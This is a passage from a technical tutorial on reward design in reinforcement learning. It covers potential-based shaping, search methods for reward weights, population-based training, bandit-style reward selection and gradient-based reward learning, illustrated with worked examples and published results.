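Lunar Lander's reward has both kinds of term. The terms for distance, speed, tilt and leg contact are changes in a property of the state, which is nearly the potential form, but the fuel term is not. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* tunes the weights on the first four terms and keeps the fuel penalty fixed, which fits this division well. But the game uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ. For an agent with γ = 0.99, this adds a penalty of 0.01 × 100 = 1 point per step for each unit of distance from the pad. At the starting distance of about 1.4, the added penalty is more than four times the penalty for firing the main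 engine. Raising the distance weight increases it further, which also encourages the agent to reach the pad sooner.

A weight that varies with the state usually breaks the guarantee. In the two-step example, suppose the shaping reward has a weight of 1 when the robot is two steps from the door and 0 when it is one step away. Stepping forward from the start still earns 0.33, but stepping back now earns 0. Going back and forth returns 0.33 / 0.19 = 1.74, more than the 0.33 + 0.9 = 1.23 from driving to the door. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, use weights that depend on both state and action, so their method relies on measuring the true reward rather than on this theorem.

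Changing the weight during an episode causes a similar problem. If it drops from 1 to 0 after the first step, a robot that moved forward keeps 0.33, while one that stood still keeps only 0.06. The solution is to apply the weight to the potential before taking the difference:

F = γ·ηₜ₊₁·Φ(s′) − ηₜ·Φ(s).

The first step then gives a reward of 0.6 wherever the robot goes. If a program changes the weight only between episodes, the ranking of policies stays the same in every episode, although the agent has to update its learned estimates after each change.

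### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko generalised this solution in 2012 to potentials that change in any way over time. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes their shaping reward as

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where Φₖ is the potential in use when the agent leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the one in use when it arrives at s′. Each arrival term again cancels the next departure term, leaving −Φ₀(s₀). The potentials must be bounded in a continuing task, or zero at the end of an episode, as before.

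This result lets a program improve its hints as it learns more about the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on it to update a potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma interprets the guarantee more narrowly, arguing that if the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the theorem applies to a larger problem whose state includes those estimates, and so doesn't guarantee that the best policies of the original task are preserved.

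Many algorithms save old steps and learn from them again, which creates another difficulty. If a program updates the arrival potential of a saved step but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the standard form, but the rewards then change whenever the potential does, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that learning converges under changing rewards.

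### Turning other hints into potentials

Some hints concern actions, such as braking before a corner, and can't be expressed as a potential that depends only on the state. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan allowed the potential to depend on the action too. The shaping terms in the return then cancel down to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action, so shaping no longer shifts every return by the same amount. To correct for this, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back to its learned action values before choosing an action (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020).

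Harutyunyan and colleagues went further in 2015 with a method that learns an additional value function to convert any given reward into a changing potential over states and actions. This was meant to let a designer add any hint without changing the best policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can still change that policy. Their replacement, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), adds the hint directly and gradually reduces its weight to zero by the end of training. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same therefore applies only at the end of training, and the agent may have learned bad habits by then.

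Another approach adds a bonus to the reward and subtracts it later in the same episode. In Generalized Reward Matching, which Bahrpeyma describes, the amount subtracted is larger than the bonus to make up for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 0.3 requires subtracting 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 one step later. Once the method has subtracted every bonus, the agent has gained nothing by going back and forth. A later method from the same researchers, ADOPS, corrects a bonus using the agent's current value estimates and doesn't need to cancel it in full. Its guarantee assumes that training ends in a stable policy.

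### Finding a good potential

The theorem holds for any potential that meets its conditions, even a misleading one. The ideal potential is each state's true value, meaning the best return the agent can get from there. In the two-step example, this is 0.9 at the start, 1 when the agent is one step from the door, and 0 at the end. Each correct step then earns a total of 0, including the prize, while stepping back gives an immediate reward of −0.19. The agent no longer has to plan ahead, because any mistake lowers its next reward.

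Anyone who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes a grid experiment from the 1999 paper in which an attempted move worked 80% of the time and went in a random direction otherwise. Ng and his colleagues estimated the steps left as the grid distance divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

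Programs can also learn such estimates from experience. An early example, *Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005), trained an agent on a sequence of related tasks. The agent learned to predict intermediate rewards, which sped up learning in later tasks. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) learns potentials across tasks. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) derives potentials from a language model's feedback, but warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Its pilot experiment didn't use the shaping, so it can't show whether the feedback helps.

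Having a language model write the reward doesn't guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. The language model in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) writes rewards that include components such as penalties for stagnation and don't have the potential-based form. Even a milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once can change which path is best.

### Faster learning is not guaranteed

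Potential-based shaping can only help by changing what the agent learns from part of an episode. The basic policy gradient multiplies each update by the return of the whole episode, and shaping adds the same constant to every return, so the update stays the same on average. If the robot never reaches the door, even an ideal potential gives this algorithm nothing useful to learn from.

Over a shorter stretch of n steps, the shaping total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on the state the agent reaches. Algorithms that combine a few observed rewards with a prediction of the rest can use this information. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for Q-learning with a table, adding a potential-based reward produces the same updates as adding Φ to the initial value estimates. Shaping therefore helps such a learner only if those initial estimates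 are reasonable.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much the choice of potential affects learning. Their agent must cross a small grid to reach a goal, passing through the one gap in a line of lava. It sees only nearby squares and learns with PPO. They compared four conditions: no shaping reward, a potential based on straight-line distance, a potential based on the shortest safe path, and a bonus for moving closer to the goal with no penalty for moving away. They ran each condition ten times and measured the average success rate over training.

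| Hint | Score, 7×7 view | Score, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 7×7 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 28.9% |
| Bonus without a charge | 0.00 | not tested | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential helped because the agent's main difficulty was finding the gap. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the share of early training episodes that ended in lava. These deaths are a side effect of the rule that final states have zero potential. In the two-step example, falling into a pit next to the start would immediately give a shaping reward of 0.6, while a step towards the door gives 0.33. Over a full episode, shaping adds the same 0.6 whether the robot falls in or reaches the door, so the best policy still avoids the pit. But an agent that hasn't yet found the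 prize has little reason to avoid the pit.

Even an accurate potential can make learning worse. In an easier version with a wall instead of lava, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without hints succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward for standing still, which is 0.06 per step in the two-step example. Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state turns this reward into a penalty, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had found that such shifts could improve learning. With the shift, two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. The tests cover only two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, but they show that training can fail even when the ranking of policies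 is preserved.

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) helps explain when hints speed up learning. It uses the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions between an action and a reward that reveals whether the action was good. When shaping makes this horizon short, the agent can concentrate on a small, critical part of the environment, and the paper's bound on learning time depends on the size of that part rather than the whole environment.

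Keeping the ranking of behaviours can hinder an imperfect learner. When the delivery robot's clumsy first attempts earn less than standing still, a potential adds the same amount to both returns, so the attempts still earn less. Training with a lower energy weight can reverse that order, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

Potential-based shaping also preserves mistakes in the original reward. P25's reward in Hungry Thirsty makes drinking forever the best policy, and adding a potential wouldn't change that. If the delivery robot's energy weight is 0.3, standing still is its best behaviour whatever potential is added.

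## Searching for weights by repeated training

No potential can correct a bad energy weight, so the weight itself has to change. The simplest method automates what engineers do by hand. A program proposes a set of weights, trains a policy on them, scores the policy on the task measure, and uses the score to propose another set. Training the policy is the inner loop and choosing the weights is the outer loop. The method doesn't require a model of how the weights affect behaviour, so it works with any learning algorithm and any task measure that a computer can calculate. The drawback is that every score requires a training run.

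### What a search costs

Suppose the delivery robot's task measure is the share of parcels delivered, and its energy weight w can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. A grid search tries evenly spaced values, so with steps of 0.05 it trains seven policies. Only the one trained at w = 0 learns the fast behaviour A, because A is best only when w is below 0.025. A grid that started at 0.05 would therefore miss A.

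The number of runs in a grid search grows exponentially with the number of weights. Testing five levels for each of nine weights requires 5⁹ = 1,953,125 runs. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) needed about 12 hours to train one robot navigation policy. At that speed, with 100 policies training at once, the full grid would take about 27 years. Since only the ratios between weights matter, a designer can fix one weight, but the remaining 390,625 runs would still take more than five years.

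Grids are therefore practical only for two or three weights. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a study of rewards with several objectives, varied the weights in steps of 0.1, keeping their sum at 1, which gave 11 combinations for two objectives and 64 for three. With ten repeats of each combination, three objectives required 640 training runs.

Random search draws each weight independently from its range. If a fraction p of the possible settings is good enough, the chance that n draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the delivery robot, the weights that lead to A fill a twelfth of the range, so 27 draws give a 90% chance of at least one hit. If each of nine weights only has to be in the correct half of its range, p is 1/512 and a 90% chance takes 1,178 draws, which is many but still far fewer than the grid needs.

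Random search also wastes less effort on weights that hardly affect the result. A 5 × 5 grid over two weights tests only five values of each, while 25 random draws test 25 values of each. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* found that in Lunar Lander the weight on tilt made little difference, while the best weight on distance depended strongly on the algorithm's settings. The paper mapped PPO's performance across 100 values of one reward weight and 100 values of one algorithm setting, with ten runs at each point, or 100,000 runs per map.

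The scale on which the program samples weights also matters. If it draws the robot's energy weight on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3, 56% of draws fall below 0.025, compared with 8% on a linear scale. A logarithmic scale makes sense when the designer doesn't know even the rough size of a weight.

### Using earlier scores to choose the next weights

Bayesian optimisation uses the scores already collected to choose the next setting to test, which grid and random search do not. It fits a statistical model to those scores, usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untested setting. An acquisition function then picks a setting where the prediction is high or the uncertainty is large. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses this method to divide a language model's reward among the tokens (word pieces) of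 a text.

A standard Gaussian process assumes that similar weights get similar scores. This assumption can fail near a switching point, such as the delivery robot's at 0.025. Some of the Lunar Lander maps also have sharp boundaries between success and failure.

Evolutionary search keeps the better candidates and makes new ones by varying or combining them. CMA-ES, a widely used version, draws each generation from a normal distribution over the weights, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the best performers. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so a sudden drop in score affects the search less, but each generation requires many candidates.

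| Search | How it picks weights | What it relies on | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Fixed list | Good region wider than the spacing | Runs multiply with each weight |
| Random | Independent draws | Good region not too small | About 2.3/p runs for a 90% chance |
| Bayesian | High prediction or high uncertainty | Similar weights score similarly | Must wait for earlier scores |
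| Evolutionary | Variations on the best so far | Better weights lie near good ones | Many candidates per generation |

A search can also save time by stopping weak candidates early. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* uses DEHB, an evolutionary search that trains many candidates for a ninth of the normal time, and only the promising ones for a third and then the full time. This relies on early scores predicting later ones, but they don't always. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) found that some of their best rewards reached peak performance only very late in training.

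Sophisticated search for reward weights may improve on random choice less than one would expect. One version in the DEHB experiments chose the weights at random and used DEHB only for the algorithm's settings. Using DEHB for both did better in six of seven comparisons, but in four of those six the gain was about 2% or less.

### Searched rewards for navigation and walking

Chiang and colleagues trained a wheeled robot in simulation to reach a nearby goal without hitting anything. The reward had six terms: a constant per step, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, distance from obstacles, and arrival. They scored each policy by its probability of reaching the goal. They used CMA-ES to choose weights for 1,000 policies, training 100 at a time for 5 million steps each. The first 100 sets of weights were random because no scores existed yet. They then ran a second search to choose the sizes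 of the neural networks, using the reward from the first.

The resulting policy scored 0.90 in training, against 0.54 for a hand-tuned one. The gap was much smaller in three unfamiliar office buildings, with more time per trip, where the searched policy succeeded in 89% of trips and the hand-tuned one in 86.5%. However, the hand-tuned policy made the robot twirl along the way, alternating between forward and reverse. On a second task, following a path, the searched policy succeeded in 98.7% of trips and the hand-tuned one in 88.3%. Some of these gains may come from the network search instead of the reward.

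The weights are hard to interpret. The penalty is 0.12 for a collision and 0.45 for every step, while the reward for arrival is 16. The reward for staying clear of obstacles, with a weight of 0.67, may have prevented collisions more than the collision penalty did, so the small penalty doesn't necessarily mean that the designers hardly cared about collisions.

Faust and colleagues applied the same approach to four simulated bodies that walk or stand up. They searched over the weights of the three or four terms in each standard reward, again training up to 1,000 policies on 100 machines. A Gaussian process chose the next weights to try, although they call the search evolutionary. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid trained with SAC, tuning the reward gave a 489% better result than tuning the algorithm's settings.

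That figure is probably exceptional. In the DEHB experiments, which used a different humanoid simulation, tuning only the reward gave 8% more distance than tuning only the algorithm's settings with SAC, and 7.5% less with PPO. For each algorithm, tuning the reward and settings together beat tuning either alone and took a similar amount of computation in total. A designer who can tune only one can't know in advance which will help more.

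The best weights also depended on the algorithm. For the humanoid's distance measure, Faust and colleagues' search with SAC weighted forward speed nearly three times as heavily as impact forces, while their search with PPO weighted impact forces four times as heavily as speed. This could be another case of reward overfitting, though many different weights may work about equally well.

Faust and colleagues' standing-up task shows why the task measure should be graded. Few policies reached the full standing height of about 1.4 metres. Many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A pass-or-fail measure would give all of these policies zero, and the search would have nothing to improve on, so Faust and colleagues used the height reached.

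### Changing weights during a run

The searches described so far train each policy from scratch with one fixed set of weights. Population-based training instead changes the weights while the policies are learning. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method as a way to find a schedule of settings within a fixed computing budget.

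The best-known use for rewards is Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Their agents played Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena, in teams of two, on randomly generated maps. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, since each five-minute game has 4,500 steps and one result. The researchers therefore gave each agent a reward weight for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The method worked as follows:

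1. Thirty agents started with different weights. Helpful events had positive weights and harmful ones negative, with sizes drawn at random between 0.1 and 10.
2. The agents played with and against others of similar skill, and each learned from its own reward.
3. The program estimated each agent's skill from its wins and losses, using the Elo rating system from chess.
4. From time to time, the program compared an agent with another one chosen at random. If the estimated chance of winning was below a threshold, given as 70%, the losing agent took over the better agent's neural network, reward weights and algorithm settings.
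5. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The program made no further changes to that agent for 1,000 games, so that it had time to learn.

Training lasted about 450,000 games. Each of the 13 reward weights had a 5% chance of changing in a copy, so about half of all copies kept every weight the same.

The final agents beat strong human players, but they also had a specialised memory and other improvements. A fairer test of the reward search compares two simpler versions that differ only in whether their reward came from the game's standard points or the evolved weights. In a side test where pairs of agents collected flags without opponents, the version with standard points scored 14 flags per match and the one with evolved weights scored 23.

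A weight schedule can succeed when every fixed weight fails. Suppose the delivery robot's task measure again subtracts 0.03 per unit of energy, which makes the gentle behaviour B slightly better than A. The robot's clumsy first attempts earn more than standing still only if the training weight is below 0.005, but B is the best behaviour only for weights from 0.025 to 0.2. If the robot gives up whenever standing still earns more, no fixed weight leads to B, but a weight that starts at 0.004 and later rises into that range can.

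Population-based training could still miss that schedule. Raising the weight from 0.004 to above 0.025 takes eleven increases of 20%, and the first ten leave the best behaviour unchanged, so selecting by score does not favour them. The method also produces a trained policy together with the history of weights that shaped it, so training a new policy on the final weights alone may not work.

The method also takes a lot of computation. All 30 Quake agents trained for the full two billion steps. *DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the method to train simulated robot arms with multi-fingered hands, and it clearly outperformed ordinary training. The largest run took 0.32 trillion steps, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which found no other use of population-based training among the papers it covered.

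### Reward selection as a bandit problem

A designer with a list of candidate rewards may not have enough compute to train a policy fully on each. Deciding how to divide training among them resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who plays only the early leader may miss a better machine, while one who plays all of them equally wastes plays on bad ones. Choosing among rewards is more complicated because each candidate's results improve as its policy learns.

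*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to reward design. ORSO keeps a separate policy for each of K candidate rewards. At each turn it picks one candidate, trains its policy for a hundredth of a normal run, and scores that policy on the task measure. The other policies stay unchanged. When the budget runs out, ORSO returns the policy with the best score.

D³RB, the picking rule that worked best, keeps a penalty number d for each candidate. All the numbers start equal, and each turn goes to the candidate with the lowest d·√n, where n is the number of turns it has had. After each turn, the rule compares the candidate's average score with the best average on the list. If the candidate trails by more than d and noise can explain, the rule doubles its d. Each doubling cuts the candidate's share of turns to a quarter. With energy weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 on the list, the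 robot with 0.3 stands still and soon loses most of its turns. The other two differ by only 15 percentage points, so separating them takes longer.

The theory concerns regret, the difference between the score that the best candidate on the list can reach and the score of the policy trained in a given turn. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret of every candidate after T turns is at most

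6·d\*·√(n\* + 1) + 5c·√((n\* + 1)·ln(K·ln T / δ)).

Here n\* is the number of turns the best candidate has had, d\* is roughly its total regret divided by √n\*, and c is a constant that depends on the noise. If d\* stays bounded, the total grows only with the square root of n\*. A robot that stands still loses the same amount at each of its turns, so the number of turns it gets can grow no faster. But the constants are large. If the best candidate loses 20 points in total over 400 turns, then d\* = 1, and the first part of the bound alone allows each other candidate to lose 120 points.

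The proof assumes that one candidate reward has a total score at least as high as any other's whenever both have had the same number of turns, and that its average score never falls. This rules out a reward that produces slow learning at first but the best final result, unless learning is just as slow with every other candidate. The proof also assumes that the measured scores stay within the expected noise.

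The guarantee is also useful only if the list contains a good reward. Zhang and colleagues measure regret against the optimal policy, but they assume that the list contains a near-optimal reward, so this is nearly the same as measuring it against the best candidate. If every energy weight on the list is above 0.2, the regret relative to the list is zero even though no parcel arrives.

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated control tasks, with 4, 8 or 16 candidate rewards written by the language model GPT-4 and a total budget of 5, 10 or 15 times the length of a normal run. At the largest budget, ORSO scored 56% higher than training each candidate in full. They estimated that it matched hand-designed rewards about as fast as full training did on up to eight times as many graphics processors. Even simple selection rules beat full training. With 48 or 96 candidates on one walking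 task, the D³RB rule still found a good reward, while greedier rules sometimes got stuck on a poor one. Eight candidates with as large a budget as possible worked best overall.

Later work has focused more on improving the list of candidates. *LLM-ALSO* (2026), a method for groups of agents that learn together, starts with two rounds of three candidates, then reviews the shaping reward at checkpoints and replaces it if a test supports the change. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026), a language model analyzes the records of all earlier runs before writing new candidates. With 128 candidates per task, this method achieved an average success rate of 92% on ten two-handed manipulation tasks, compared with 79% for the best of five other language-model searches.

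### How many runs and seeds to budget for

Two training runs with the same reward weights can end very differently, because the starting network and the agent's exploration are random. Researchers control this randomness with a number called a seed. The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) describes variation between seeds and the computation needed for repeated full training as practical obstacles to automation.

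Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With three seeds per candidate, the difference between two candidates' averages has a standard error of about 8 points, so even the 15-point gap between A and B is uncertain. With ten seeds, the standard error is about 4.5 points. Running ten seeds for every candidate would waste computation, since most candidates are clearly bad. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses three per candidate as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

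The DEHB experiments also used three seeds during the search, then retrained each winner with ten new seeds, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Each search had a budget of 133 full training runs for PPO and 80 for SAC, and the researchers repeated each search five times to check reliability. Searches took from 4 hours for Lunar Lander with PPO to 120 hours for a robot arm wiping a table.

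For a handful of weights, a reasonable plan is to train 30 candidates with three seeds each, then the best three with ten new seeds each. One machine can finish these 120 runs in 30 hours if each takes 15 minutes. If each takes 12 hours, the plan needs 60 days on one machine or six days on ten. When that is too slow, stopping weak candidates early or dividing training time among candidates as ORSO does can shorten the search.

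The score used to rank candidates can also favour consistency. In one version of the DEHB experiments, the program subtracted the standard deviation across episodes from the average score. For the humanoid with SAC, this reduced the variation between episodes from 12% of the average distance to 1%, without reducing the distance.

Plain search is the right choice when training is short, the weights are few, several machines are available, and the designer has a graded task measure they trust. It is also a useful baseline for more complicated methods, which should beat a random search with the same number of training steps. Even gradient methods can use some search, as MORSE does when it restarts from weights unlike those it has already tried. Plain search is a poor choice when each run takes weeks or wears out a real robot, or when a dozen weights all need to be nearly right.

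## Adjusting weights by gradient while the policy trains

A search over reward weights uses only the final score from each training run. A gradient method also estimates how that score would change if each weight were slightly higher, so it can improve all the weights during a single run. The policy gradient already provides such an estimate for the policy's own parameters. The estimate is harder to compute for reward weights because they affect behaviour only through what the policy learns, so the program has to differentiate through the learning process.

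### The two-level problem

Let φ stand for everything adjustable in the reward. It can be a short list of weights, or the parameters of a neural network that outputs a different weight in every state. Write G(θ, φ) for the average return under that reward of a policy with parameters θ, and M(θ) for the policy's average task measure. The inner loop looks for

θ\*(φ) = the θ that maximises G(θ, φ),

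and the outer loop looks for

φ\* = the φ that maximises M(θ\*(φ)).

This is the optimal reward problem for a learner that always finds the best policy. Mathematicians call problems of this form bilevel optimisation. By the chain rule, the gradient that the outer loop needs is

dM/dφ = ∇M(θ\*) · dθ\*/dφ.

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient, with the task measure in place of the training reward. The measure therefore only has to give each episode a score, which can be as crude as 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. A measure that compares several training runs, such as consistency across seeds, doesn't fit this form, although a plain search can use it. The second factor is how much the trained policy's parameters would change if the reward changed, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

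### Looking one update ahead

The cheapest estimate considers only the next policy update. With learning rate α, an ordinary training step is

θ′ = θ + α·∇θG(θ, φ).

The old parameters θ are already settled, so φ affects θ′ only through the gradient on the right. This gives dθ′/dφ = α·∇²θφG, where ∇²θφG is a matrix of how much each component of the policy gradient changes with each reward parameter. The outer gradient is then

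dM(θ′)/dφ = α·∇M(θ′)·∇²θφG(θ, φ).

For a weighted sum of terms this becomes much simpler. If Gᵢ(θ) is the average discounted total of term i, then G is w₁·G₁ + … + wₙ·Gₙ, and the gradient for one weight is

dM(θ′)/dwᵢ = α·∇M(θ′)·∇Gᵢ(θ).

When term i pushes the policy in a direction that improves the task measure, the product on the right is positive and the term's weight rises. The weight falls when the term pushes the other way. For example, the energy term pushes the delivery robot towards standing still, but deliveries require moving, so the energy weight falls.

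The drawback of a one-step gradient is that it can miss rewards whose benefits come much later. The best reward in Singh and colleagues' box experiment made the agent open boxes long before they contained any food. The agent would have eaten no more than before one update after a change to that reward, so the one-step gradient would have been zero.

### Differentiating through a finished policy

An alternative is to train the policy until it stops improving and then ask how the stopping point would move. At that point the slope of the training objective is zero:

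∇θG(θ\*(φ), φ) = 0.

This holds for every φ, so the left side stays at zero as φ changes, and its total derivative must be zero too:

∇²θθG · dθ\*/dφ + ∇²θφG = 0.

Solving for the unknown gives the implicit gradient,

dθ\*/dφ = −[∇²θθG]⁻¹ · ∇²θφG.

The Hessian, ∇²θθG, describes how sharply the objective curves around its peak. The flatter the peak, the farther a given change in the reward moves it. The formula doesn't depend on how the policy reached the peak, so the program doesn't need to store the training history.

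The formula requires that training has reached a point where the slope is zero, that the objective has second derivatives there, and that the Hessian has an inverse. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, assume that the learner converges and that the inverse exists, and add a penalty to the policy's objective to make the inverse more likely to exist.

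Calculating the inverse directly is too expensive for most neural networks. A policy with 10,000 parameters has a Hessian with 100 million entries. The usual shortcut is a matrix version of the series 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …. With K = −∇²θθG, which has only positive eigenvalues (curvatures along its main directions) at a well-defined peak,

K⁻¹ = η·[ I + (I − ηK) + (I − ηK)² + … ],

where I is the identity matrix and η is a positive number smaller than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. A program stops after a few terms. It also multiplies each term by the vector ∇M as it goes, so it never has to store the matrix, and the cost of each term grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

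The series also connects the two methods. Its first term alone is η·∇M·∇²θφG, the one-step gradient with learning rate η. Each further term adds the effect of one more update near the peak.

### The gradient for the delivery robot

The delivery robot is small enough to calculate all of this exactly. Suppose it chooses behaviour A, B or C with probability proportional to exp(θ_A), exp(θ_B) or 1. Its training objective is the expected return plus 0.1 times the entropy of the choice, a measure of how evenly the robot spreads its choices. The best parameters are then each behaviour's return divided by 0.1:

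θ_A = (0.95 − 10w)/0.1 and θ_B = (0.80 − 4w)/0.1.

This is a softmax policy with a temperature of 0.1, so it mostly picks the behaviour with the highest return but sometimes picks the others. Raising w by a small amount lowers θ_A by 100 times that amount and θ_B by 40 times.

Let the task measure be the success rate. At w = 0.1, raising θ_A by one small unit raises success by 0.00175 units, and raising θ_B raises it by 0.01225. The chain rule gives

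dM/dw = −100 × 0.00175 − 40 × 0.01225 ≈ −0.67.

Lowering the weight by 0.01 would therefore add about 0.7 percentage points of success.

| Energy weight w | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Success | dM/dw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.2% | 81.6% | 0.2% | 82.6% | −1.42 |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 97.1% | 1.8% | 78.7% | −0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | −8.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 1.4% | −0.57 |
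| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0006% | 99.9994% | 0.0005% | −0.0002 |

The gradient is largest at w = 0.2, where B and C have equal returns. At w = 0.5, where the reward is worst, the gradient is almost zero. The parameter θ_B still falls by 40 units per unit of w, but the robot stands still so reliably that success barely depends on θ_B.

With an outer step size of 0.01 and exact gradients, it would take about 12,700 updates to lower the weight from 0.5 to 0.3, and then only seven more to bring it below 0.2. A real program has to estimate the gradient from episodes. At w = 0.5 the robot makes a gentle trip about once in 163,000 attempts, so a batch of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of containing one. A batch without a gentle trip gives a gradient estimate of exactly zero.

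The temperature helps because a robot that always chose the best behaviour would have a gradient of zero everywhere except at the switching points, where its success rate would jump. Gupta and colleagues describe the same problem and penalise large policy parameters or reward entropy in the inner loop, so that the policy changes gradually. The table shows that such smoothing doesn't solve the problem far from a switching point. A higher temperature would spread the slope more widely, but the robot would then choose bad behaviours more often.

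At w = 0.1, the exact gradient is −0.67. With η equal to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K, the series gives −0.06 after one term, −0.38 after five, −0.56 after ten and −0.65 after twenty. The sign is right from the first term, which is enough to tune one weight, but with several weights a short series can also get their relative importance wrong.

The gradient is negative in every row because the behaviours that use more energy also deliver more. An unrestricted outer loop would therefore push w below zero and reward the robot for using energy. At w = −0.1, the robot almost always picks A and succeeds 95% of the time. A designer who cares about energy has to include it in the task measure or restrict the weight's range.

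### From planning agents to learning agents

The first method in this line of work, introduced in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), had no inner training loop. It uses gradients to adjust the reward parameters of an agent that plans. At every step, the agent scores its actions by looking a fixed number of steps ahead in a model of the world, then chooses among them with a softmax. The method learns only the reward parameters, so they act as the policy's parameters. The derivative of an action's score follows a recursion similar to planning. It equals the derivative of the immediate reward plus γ times the average derivative of the best next action's score.

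Sorg and colleagues tested this in another small world, with three corridors and a worm that was never more than six steps away. The method improved the reward within a single run of 5,000 steps. It helped at every planning depth below six, but at depth six no improvement was possible.

They also gave some agents a false model in which the corridors had no walls between them. When the reward had a separate value for every combination of observation and action, these agents still reached the best possible score, though they took more than ten times as long. Sorg and colleagues prove that a reward this flexible can make up for any error in the model. But the learned reward mixes the goal with corrections to the model, so it may be useless to an agent with a better model.

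In an agent that learns its policy, the reward acts through the training updates. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, handled this with the one-step gradient. Their method, LIRPG, adds the output of a second neural network to the task's own reward. At each iteration:

1. The agent runs an episode and updates its policy on the sum of both rewards.
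2. The program estimates how the updated policy would score on the task's own reward alone.
3. It differentiates that estimate through the policy update and adjusts the second network.

Step 2 would normally require a new episode with the updated policy. LIRPG halves the amount of data needed by reusing the old episode and multiplying each action's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old probability.

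LIRPG scored higher than the same learner without it on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% on nine of them, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The comparison favours LIRPG somewhat, because Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of two extra settings on each game and reported the best, while the ordinary learner kept its default settings. A second experiment avoided this problem by using the same settings for all five of its simulated walking and running tasks, in which the agent received its accumulated reward only every 20 steps. LIRPG clearly beat PPO on four of the tasks and did worse on the fifth, which used a four-legged robot called Ant.

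In a further test on the same tasks, the policy trained only on the learned reward, without the task's own. On three tasks it did about as well as with both rewards, on one it did worse, and on another it did better. The second network had evidently learned much of the task, rather than just adding a general incentive to stay alive.

### Good, bad and random hints

LIRPG invents a reward from nothing, but a designer often has hints already and doesn't know how far to trust them. Hu and colleagues address this case with a method called BiPaRS. The training reward is

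r(s, a) + z(s, a)·f(s, a),

where r is the true reward, f is the designer's hint, and z is a learned weight that depends on the state and action. They tried three ways to estimate the effect of z on the policy. One gives the weight to the policy as an extra input, so that the program can differentiate the policy with respect to it directly. Another is the one-step gradient. The last also keeps a running record of how earlier weights affected the current parameters, which is more accurate but much more expensive.

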